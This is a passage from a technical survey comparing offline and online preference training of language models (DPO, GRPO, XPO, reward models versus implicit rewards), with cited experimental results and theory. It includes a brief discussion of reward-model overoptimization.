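If the benefit lies in optimization, a change to the training procedure might bring offline training level with online training. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, achieved this on some data with two changes to DPO, GRPO and a related method called KTO:

- **Updating the reference policy.** Every few steps, they replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy under training.
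- **Clipping.** They limited the ratio between each token's probability under the policy and under the reference to between 0.22 and 4.48. A token outside this range no longer affects the update.

They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow instructions and used the same public reward model to label the online and offline responses. Under the original losses, online training had a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times that of offline training. With both changes, offline training performed about as well as online training. Offline GRPO also trained more than six times as fast as online GRPO.

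Updating the reference produced most of the improvement, but closing the gap completely also required clipping. The online runs updated their reference too, while the ordinary offline runs kept theirs fixed, so part of the original gap may not have come from fresh responses. Lanchantin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which DPO with occasional resampling beat fully on-policy DPO when the reference was updated more often. Updating the reference also removes the fixed anchor to the starting model, so runs can differ in how far they drift from it. Tang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing methods at equal KL divergence, and online training still did better.

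The changes worked only when the offline responses were reasonably likely under the starting model. Liu and colleagues got significantly worse results when they trained on the quarter of the data that was least likely under that model, where the typical probability per token was between about 0.36 and 0.70. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding about data close to the starting model, even though the two groups used different losses and models of very different ages.

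Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, using a program to check the answers, and sampled new responses only once every 64 updates. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse on this schedule than when it sampled at every update. The modified version reached 59.3% on Math500, the same as fully online training. Updating the reference model at every step made training collapse on this task, so they updated it every 12 to 24 steps.

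Liu and colleagues explain their method with prospect theory, a model from behavioral economics in which people overweight extreme outcomes. They argue that clipping imitates how people perceive probabilities. However, they never measured how people perceive a language model's output, and the method also works on math, where human perception has no obvious role. This suggests a simpler explanation, which is that clipping and frequent reference updates limit how abruptly training can change the policy. That limit is useful when the policy did not generate the training responses.

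## New labels and exploration

If online training collects judgments of the policy's new responses from people, a stronger model or a checker, it gains information that the original comparisons lack. How much it gains depends on which responses they judge.

Suppose a good response has a probability of 1% under the starting policy. Of 1,000 pairs drawn from that policy, about 20 will contain this response and a different one, enough to estimate its win rate with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If training on those pairs raises its probability to 10%, the next 1,000 pairs will contain about 180 such comparisons. At 50%, they will contain about 500. A learner that kept sampling from the starting policy would need about 25,000 pairs to collect 500 comparisons.

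### Each round improves the next

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues turn this effect into a theorem about a simplified policy:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(θ · φ(x, y))

Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of numerical features of the response, and training adjusts only their weights, θ. This is roughly like training only the last layer of a language model. Some setting of the weights, θ*, gives the optimal policy. The theorem is about the distance r between θ and θ*, which is at most R at the start.

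Coverage also concerns features here. A policy covers the optimal policy well if the features of its responses vary as much in every direction as the optimal policy's do. C(r) is the worst coverage ratio of any policy within distance r of the optimal policy, and it never exceeds e^(2r).

The learner runs iterative DPO, fitting each new policy to the latest batch of labeled pairs alone. After each round, the distance is at most r′ with high probability, where

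r′² = s × C(r)

The factor s shrinks roughly in proportion to the batch size. To illustrate the process, we can take the worst case C(r) = e^(2r), with a starting distance of 3 and s = 0.01.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage ratio | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

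By the same formula, an offline learner would need more than 300 batches from the starting policy to get as close. Further on-policy rounds hardly help, because the noise in a single batch is now the limit. If the batches were a fifth as large, the bound after the first round would be 4.5, which is worse than the starting distance, so the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

To come within a distance ε of the target, the two kinds of learner need roughly these numbers of comparisons, with C standing for C(R):

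- **Offline:** at least C/ε²
- **On-policy:** the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε)

The offline figure is a lower limit for any method that learns only from samples from the starting policy, when that policy is as unhelpful as possible. The table uses R = 5 and C = 10,000.

| ε | Offline | R²/ε² | C × ln(R/ε) | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 million | 2,500 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 250,000 | 62,000 | 250,000 |
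| 0.001 | 10 billion | 25 million | 85,000 | 25 million |

Both formulas omit constants and the effect of the number of features, so they show how the requirements grow, not how many labels a real run would need. The exponential separation that Kim, Yun and colleagues describe applies only to the coverage term, where ln(R/ε) replaces 1/ε². On-policy training still needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² to average out noise, so its advantage stops growing at C/R², or 400 in this example. If C were 25, the two formulas would give the same answer at these values of ε, so on-policy training gains little when the starting policy already covers the target well.

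The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the target, that each update finds the exact minimum of the loss, and that labels follow the true Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the labeler's preferences differ from the true ones, the policy converges to match the labeler's.

The offline disadvantage also depends on whether the learner must estimate the sizes of reward gaps or only identify the best response. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, requires only that a learned reward rank the best response first. If the best response always leads by a fixed margin, the number of offline comparisons needed grows as log(1/ε), where ε is now the expected loss of reward from choosing the wrong response. Suppose one response beats another 73% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the estimated win rate still has a standard error of over four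 percentage points, but the chance that the majority favors the wrong response is below one in 10,000. Best-of-N sampling needs only the ranking, while a KL-penalized policy also depends on the sizes of the reward gaps. If the reference policy rarely produces the best response, useful comparisons will still accumulate slowly.

Well-chosen data could replace much of the repeated sampling. Kim, Yun and colleagues construct a fixed distribution of responses that covers every direction in feature space. If half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough, whatever the starting policy's coverage. Constructing the distribution requires optimizing over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model. The approach also doesn't account for why the order of the data mattered in Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment.

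### Repeated sampling in practice

Kim, Yun and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on Reddit summaries with a Pythia policy of about 1.4 billion parameters. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labeled two new summaries of each post in every round, and GPT-5 mini judged the results. The on-policy model kept improving over five rounds. The offline model, which made five passes over the first round's data, stopped improving early and then got worse.

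However, the on-policy model had five times as many labels. The experiment shows that labeling new responses is better than reusing old labels, but it does not establish the theorem's stronger result, that labeling new responses is better than collecting an equal number of new labels on the starting policy's responses.

For general chat, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct using an existing public reward model to label the preferences. They also tried preference distillation, which trains on the reward model's probabilities instead of its choice of winner. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

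| Training | DPO | Preference distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Offline, three passes | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| On-policy, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.9% |
| On-policy, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.4% |
| On-policy, round 3 | 45.4% | 44.0% |

One round of on-policy DPO scored slightly below three offline passes, and on-policy DPO scored higher only with resampling. This fits the explanation that the benefit comes from better samples in later rounds, but extra training on fresh responses could produce the same pattern.

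### Optimism about unseen responses

On-policy DPO explores only passively. It samples from the current policy, so it can miss a response that the policy almost never gives. Suppose β = 0.05 and one response has a reward 1 higher than every other but a reference probability of one in 100 million. The optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by e^20, or about 485 million, so it gives the response 83% of the time. A passive learner would need about 100 million samples to see it once.

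Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can fail in this way even with two possible responses. For small β, there is a reference policy from which online DPO has a constant probability of staying well short of the optimum for up to ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds of one comparison each. That is about six rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

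Their remedy, XPO, follows a principle from reinforcement learning called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which tells a learner to act on the most favorable view of the world that its data allow. If that view is right, the learner collects a high reward. If it is wrong, the learner finds out. In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a label, and minimizes

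DPO loss on all pairs so far + α Σ log π(y_ref | x)

where y_ref is the reference policy's response in each pair and α sets the strength of the bonus. The second term rewards the policy for making those responses less likely, which frees probability for others.

The derivation of DPO shows why this counts as optimism. For an optimal policy, β log Z(x) equals r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and it is also the highest penalized reward any policy can achieve on the prompt. If the data fix a response's reward, lowering its probability implies a higher β log Z(x), as if better responses were available.

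In the earlier case where labelers never compared C with anything, XPO's extra term favors, among policies that fit the data equally well, those that nearly always answer C, because these policies make A and B least likely. The pessimistic method χPO would avoid them. XPO will soon get labels for C and an offline learner never will, so both approaches make sense in their own settings.

XPO's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the reference policy covers the target. The number of comparisons XPO needs to come within ε of the best penalized reward is proportional to 1/ε² and to coverability, which measures how well the best single distribution of responses could cover every policy in the class. If the class includes, for every response, a policy that always gives that response, coverability equals the number of possible responses and the guarantee is useless. The guarantee helps only when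 the class is much more restricted, so that learning about some responses carries over to others. It also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the XPO loss, which is harder than for DPO because the bonus makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies.

Some exploration bonuses do not encourage exploration. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) examines two earlier methods that give the reward model a bonus for raising the highest penalized reward a policy can achieve. It proves that, with a KL penalty, the bonus does not change the resulting policy. Intuitively, adding a constant to every response's score increases the bonus without affecting the policy. XPO's term depends on the probabilities of particular responses, so adding a constant does not increase it.

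### What the starting model allows

XPO reduces the number of labels needed, but a learner also has to generate the responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and generated responses separately. They summarize the starting model by a coverage coefficient, the optimal policy's largest density ratio. For the response with a reference probability of one in 100 million, the ratio is 83 million.

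XPO's guarantee shows that a method can learn from few labels without good coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that any method that uses few labels must, in the worst case, generate a number of samples on the order of the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling that depends on β. In their proof, the learner has to find a single hidden good response. It can either sample from the reference policy until the response appears or guess weights θ that would make the response likely, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of features.

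Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, meets both limits for the same simplified policies that Kim, Yun and colleagues study. It works in two phases:

1. It draws many pairs from the reference policy, but requests labels only when the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that the labeled pairs don't yet cover. A large amount of sampling therefore costs few labels.
2. It fits a reward model, samples further responses from the reference policy, and accepts each with a probability that depends on its estimated reward. Where the first phase left the reward uncertain, it ignores the estimate.

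XPO instead explores by sampling from the policies it trains. Assuming a standard conjecture that certain search problems are hard, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can always be efficient in both labels and computation, whatever loss it uses.

Exploring token by token could reduce the computation. Even if the optimal policy at most doubles the probability of each token, it could make a 100-token response 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on the per-token ratio of 2 rather than the ratio for the whole response, but it needs the stronger assumption that the optimal policy has the same simple form at every token.

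### How much deliberate exploration adds

A strong KL penalty makes exploration less important because it keeps the optimal policy near responses that the reference policy already gives. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyze a learner that acts on its current reward estimate alone. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, the same rate as for optimistic methods. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound also contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but 485 million at β = 0.05. The result is therefore consistent with the failure that Xie and colleagues describe, which occurs when β is small. In simulations, Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for more elaborate methods.

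With real language models, the gain from optimism has been small. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, with and without the XPO bonus. A preference model supplied the labels.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
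| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

The bonus added about two points on each chat benchmark after three rounds, while iterative DPO without it gained more than 15 points over the starting model. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by three or four points between runs with different random seeds, so the experiment can't establish that the bonus helped.

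Later methods change how the bonus works. Li and colleagues report that theirs beat iterative training without a bonus and several earlier methods, including XPO. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces a uniform bonus with one computed from past data, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a different sampling scheme.

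The largest reported gains come from choosing more carefully which pairs to label. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with simulated human choices from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared four ways to collect and use the labels:

- **Offline RLHF** collects every label on the starting policy's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy against it.
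- **Periodic RLHF** collects about 25,600 labels at a time from the latest policy, then retrains the reward model and policy from scratch on everything so far.
- **Online RLHF** updates both models after every batch of 64 labels.
- **Information-directed exploration** adds an estimate of uncertainty to online RLHF.

The uncertainty estimate comes from 100 small networks attached to the reward model. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the networks. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the method ranked "positive" against "Neutral" as the most informative pair and "Positive" against "Positive sentiment" as the least informative.

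With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they get that figure by extrapolating fitted curves far beyond the data. Exploration explains only part of the tenfold reduction, because online RLHF, which also uses fresh responses but picks its pairs at random, beat offline RLHF too. The experiments used the same simulator to supply the labels and judge the results, and real people would be less consistent.

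This method chooses among responses the policy already produces, much as SpannerSampling chooses which samples to label. It therefore needs fewer labels, but it does not solve the harder problem of finding a response the policy almost never gives.

### Why new labels can't explain the same-data gap

The offline baseline in Asghari and colleagues' experiment is a form of same-data online training. The tenfold saving is therefore an advantage over same-data reinforcement learning, and it can't explain why such training beats offline DPO.

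The theorems on coverage improvement and optimism can't explain that either, because they require a labeler who knows the true preferences. Kim, Yun and colleagues also analyze policies that learn from reward-model scores. More rounds bring the policy closer to the optimum for the reward model, but the upper bound on its error never falls below the reward model's own error.

Improving coverage might still help the policy learn from the reward model, as long as the reward model predicts preferences better than an offline policy's implicit reward does. Optimism would probably do harm, because it would push the policy towards responses unlike those in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are least reliable and nobody is available to correct them.

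A reward model also seems useful when new labels are plentiful. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy directly from each new batch of choices, without a reward model. Their best version improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of online RLHF with a reward model.

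## Why reward models rank responses better than policies do

In same-data online training, a reward model scores responses that nobody has compared. This helps only if its scores are more accurate than the policy's own preferences among those responses. One explanation of RLHF's advantage is that a reward model usually ranks unfamiliar responses better than the implicit reward of a policy trained on the same comparisons does, so its labels correct mistakes that offline training leaves in place.

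The first results gave little sign of such a difference. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they found that its policies seemed to generalize to new data about as well as PPO's, but they called for a more thorough study.

### Accuracy on new data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) directly compared reward models and DPO policies in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both from three small language models on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF. They then measured how often each gave the preferred response the higher score, on held-out comparisons from the training dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three training datasets.

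| Starting model | Same dataset, reward model | Same dataset, implicit reward | Other datasets, reward model | Other datasets, implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

On familiar data, reward models and policies ranked responses about equally well, with the reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the reward model was ahead in over 90% of the experiments, usually by a few points.

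New datasets differ in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied these separately. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the responses with ones that Llama 3 8B generated and GPT-4 labeled. The reward model did better in both tests. The second test is closer to online training, where the prompts stay similar but the responses change.

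When Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, however, the implicit reward was about a percentage point more accurate than the reward model on two of the five other datasets. It also scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, while the reward model scored 56.3%. With either of the other two training datasets, the reward model led on RewardBench by six or seven points.

A difference of a few points in accuracy can matter in training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt. Either a reward model trained on UltraFeedback or the DPO policy's own implicit reward ranked the responses, and the policy then trained on the best and worst. The scores are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

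| Labeler | Starting model | Offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Fresh responses added one point when the implicit reward ranked them and almost four when the reward model did, so most of the gain in this experiment depended on using the reward model. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with adjusted labels, training got worse when the probabilities came from a DPO policy instead of a reward model.

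Comparisons between published models can show larger gaps, but they don't hold the training data fixed. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 55.4%, while three explicit reward models scored between 61.9% and 70.0%.

### Three ways to score a response

DPO's implicit reward differs from a reward model's score in that it sums token log-probabilities and measures them relative to the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues separated these two differences by training a third scorer that sums the log-probabilities without the reference policy. They trained all three on the same summarization data, starting from the same Pythia models.

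The reward model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, followed by the plain sum of log-probabilities and then DPO's implicit reward. Scoring token by token therefore lowers accuracy, and including the reference policy lowers it further.

They then used each scorer to pick the best of N new summaries, sampled from either the starting policy or the offline DPO policy. As N grew, the scorers' win rates came to follow the same order as their held-out accuracies. Even DPO's implicit reward improved the summaries when it selected among the DPO policy's own samples, but the reward model selected much better ones.

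Swamy and colleagues don't regard this as a full explanation. Models that rank familiar responses more accurately often do better on unfamiliar ones too, so the researchers still had to explain why two models with the same data and starting point would differ on familiar responses.

### How one comparison changes other scores

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to the network's last layer. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. A reward model uses a single list of weights to compute its score from the representation of the complete response. A policy has a separate list of weights for every token in the vocabulary, which it uses at each position to compute the probability of the next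 token.

To see how this affects learning, Razin and colleagues hold the representations fixed and let training change only the last layer. Suppose the model takes one gradient step on a comparison between y_w and y_l. For a reward model, the score of some other response y′ changes by

η g ⟨h(y′), h(y_w) − h(y_l)⟩

Here h is the joint representation of a prompt and response, η is the learning rate, and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in the same direction. The score of y′ rises if its representation is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The words affect the score only through the representation, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response rises too.

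For an implicit reward, the change is approximately

η g β² [Σ ρ(y′_k, w_l) ⟨h_k, h_l⟩ over y_w − the same sum over y_l]

Each sum runs over every pairing of a token y′_k in the new response with a token w_l in the training response, and h_k and h_l represent the text before those tokens. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens:

ρ = 1[same token] − P(y′_k in place of w_l) − P(w_l in place of y′_k) + Σ P(t in the first position) P(t in the second position)

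The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and the last sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. When the tokens match, ρ is positive and the implicit reward behaves much like a reward model. When they differ, ρ can be negative, especially if either token would have been a likely choice in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, so making one more likely tends to make the others less likely.

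Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the answer is a single token. Training favors "yes" over "no". Suppose also that the reward model represents each answer as a single number measuring agreement: 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "certainly", −0.9 for "nope" and −1 for "no". The table shows the direction and relative size of the changes after one small training step. The two columns of changes use different units.

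| Answer | Starting probability | Change in reward model's score | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| certainly | 0.2 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| nope | 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

The reward model raises the score of "certainly" along with that of "yes". The implicit rewards of "certainly" and "nope" both fall by the difference between the starting probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" and "no" had started out equally likely, the implicit rewards of "certainly" and "nope" would not have changed. In either case, the policy has not learned whether "certainly" is better than "nope".

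Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token responses and fixed representations. If both models can fit the training comparisons, gradient descent makes both fit them perfectly. On comparisons between tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training. The weights for those tokens never change, so the gap between their implicit rewards stays at zero. The reward model's weights instead approach those that separate the training pairs by the widest margin, and the model correctly ranks any new pair that those widest-margin weights rank correctly.

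These errors also affect what the policy writes, because its implicit reward is proportional to the change in a response's log-probability. In the example, DPO makes "certainly" less likely even though it means the same as the preferred answer. During online training, the policy would still sometimes answer "certainly", the reward model would score that answer nearly as high as "yes", and the next update could restore its probability. Razin and colleagues suggest reliance on particular tokens as a possible cause of DPO's disadvantage, but their experiments measure only how well models rank responses.

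### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The theory's assumptions are restrictive, so Razin and colleagues tested its main prediction with longer responses and with all parameters free to change. In a simple test, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. After training, both the reward models and the policies ranked the original responses perfectly. The researchers then substituted paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the policies' implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

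That is far worse than guessing, and worse than the 50% in the one-token theorem. With longer responses, the negative coefficients can push a paraphrase of the preferred answer below a paraphrase of the rejected one. But the test was unusually favorable to the theory because it used only four versions of each answer, so the model could easily fit the training data by memorizing a few words.

Razin and colleagues ran a more realistic test with six language models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of scorer on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, and both fitted this data almost perfectly. They then measured accuracy on new comparisons, on GPT-4.1's paraphrases and translations of them, and on math and code.

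| Test comparisons | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The reward models were more accurate than the policies' implicit rewards on all four versions of UltraFeedback. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both by between six and seven points. Translation into French, which replaces most of the words, narrowed the gap because it lowered the reward models' accuracy by almost 11 points and the implicit rewards' by only three. If sensitivity to wording were the whole cause of the gap, both changes should have widened it.

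Razin and colleagues answer that ordinary test responses already differ in wording from the training responses, which would explain why the gap exists from the start. This could also partly explain why Lin and colleagues found no gap on familiar data. They trained on tens of thousands of comparisons or more, so their test responses probably contained fewer new expressions. But Swamy and colleagues still found a gap after training on about 93,000 comparisons, so the amount of data can't be the only reason the results differ.

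Training on math gave clearer support. Razin and colleagues trained reward models and implicit rewards on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, and both ranked about 97% of new comparisons from the same source correctly. On RewardBench's math problems, which they treat as the same subject in different wording, the reward models were right 98.8% of the time and the implicit rewards 51.5%.

Reward models were not consistently more accurate than implicit rewards when tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on. The implicit rewards were more accurate on code after training on either chat or math. After training on chat, they were also 22 points more accurate on RewardBench's math problems, where the reward models did little better than guessing. Razin and colleagues don't establish why. Lin and colleagues found the reverse on RewardBench's reasoning problems after training Gemma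 2B on UltraFeedback. The reward model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. They used an older starting model and a much larger dataset, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

New wording is usually the more relevant case for the puzzle about RLHF, because the policy answers prompts much like those in the preference data but words its answers differently. If developers instead run reinforcement learning on prompts from a different field, these results give little reason to expect better labels from a reward model than from an implicit reward.

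Further tests with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ruled out two simpler causes. A reward model normally uses only the representation of the finished response, while an implicit reward also depends on the representations of unfinished text, which might be misleading. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because reward models that averaged the representations at every position kept their advantage. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward didn't close the gap either, as Swamy and colleagues had also found. Razin and colleagues also argue, from an experiment with a graph puzzle, that the policy's need to generate good responses as well as judge them doesn't explain why implicit rewards do worse.

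Another variant prompts a language model to judge whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. After training on UltraFeedback, it reached 71.4% on new comparisons and 66.7% on paraphrases, much closer to the reward models than to the implicit rewards. The difficulty therefore arises from scoring a response by the probability of its own words, not from using token probabilities to express a judgment.

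Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but policy-gradient methods also use the size of the difference. The reward models separated the two responses in a pair by more, relative to the overall spread of their scores, than the implicit rewards did (1.01 against 0.81 on UltraFeedback). Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that reinforcement learning has little gradient to follow when rewards vary little. A reward model may therefore make training faster as well as more accurate.

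### When training exploits the reward model

Reward models also become less accurate away from their training data, and Swamy and colleagues raise this as an objection to the whole explanation. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of reward models fell by about ten points on new datasets. Reinforcement learning can greatly magnify such errors.

Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly except that it gives its highest score to one type of bad response, which makes up 1% of the policy's output. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one response of this type and one of another type, so the reward model is still about 98% accurate. But if we keep the highest-scoring of 25 samples, we keep a bad response whenever one appears, which is 22% of the time. If the policy then learns to imitate the responses we kept, we will keep a bad one 99.8% of the time in the next round.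 A KL penalty slows this process, but the example shows how an error that barely lowers accuracy on a fixed test can largely determine what the policy learns.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a case of overoptimization with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which are language models that give their verdicts as text. The two performed about equally well on standard benchmarks. When each provided the rewards for training a Qwen3-8B policy in the same setup, both policies earned steadily higher rewards. On independent tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

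*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on prompts from the reinforcement learning stage was a much better predictor of which reward model would produce the best policy than accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark. Higher accuracy on RewardBench2 was associated with worse results. Even a test that uses prompts from the reinforcement learning stage may not contain the responses a policy will produce later in training.

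### Better judges that train worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether the more accurate of two judges also gives better training labels. They chose creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. This reference judge then supplied the labels for training smaller judges and rated the resulting policies.

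The smaller judges were either "answer-only" models, trained with supervised fine-tuning to name the better story immediately, or "thinking" models, trained with GRPO to reason in text before answering. Thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds to label new stories for online DPO. The table shows how many Elo points higher the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked than the policy trained with the thinking judge. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

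| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead, Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Policies trained with thinking judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. In a separate comparison with 4-billion-parameter models, the policy trained with a thinking judge peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501. By then, a policy trained with the same kind of judge, but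 without fine-tuning the judge, had reached 542.

More training could also make a thinking judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

These results depend heavily on the reference judge. It was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it and the answer-only judges may share biases unrelated to writing quality. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only run began with the same line, which few readers would consider a sign of quality. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only policy's story in 42, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained,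 so the experiment can't show that reasoning causes the problem.

Both kinds of judge are separate reward models, so the experiment doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' finding that a reward model labels better than an implicit reward. But it means a few points of accuracy on a fixed dataset are weak evidence of how well training will work. Tang and colleagues' offline policies likewise ranked the original pairs better than the online policies did, but wrote worse responses.

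Judge size mattered more consistently than accuracy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating rose from 1,488 with an answer-only judge of the same size to 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. But Ivison and colleagues gained little from a reward model five times the size of their policy, even though it was much better at picking the best of 16 responses. Their tests mostly covered factual knowledge, reasoning, coding and safety, where a policy may lack the ability to act on better feedback, whereas a story can improve in many ways that need no new knowledge.

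## What theory says when models are too simple or data too few

RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can both represent the right answer and labels are unlimited. Neither condition is likely to hold for a real language model. With unlimited labels, the better method depends on whether the reward model or the policy is too simple. With limited labels, RLHF does better in theory when the reward is simpler to estimate than the policy that maximizes it.

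### Four cases with unlimited data

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods under exact optimization and judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is too simple |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | Tie | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy class is too simple** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

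When the reward class is adequate, RLHF recovers the true reward and then maximizes the real objective over the policies the network can represent. DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, which may be a different policy when the class is limited. If only the policy class is adequate, DPO does better because it finds the optimal policy, while RLHF maximizes an incorrect reward.

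A small example shows how DPO can fall short. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, Left, Middle and Right, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and it gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, 1 and e^(−θ). Raising θ shifts probability towards Left and lowering it shifts probability towards Right, so the probability of Middle always stays between the other two.

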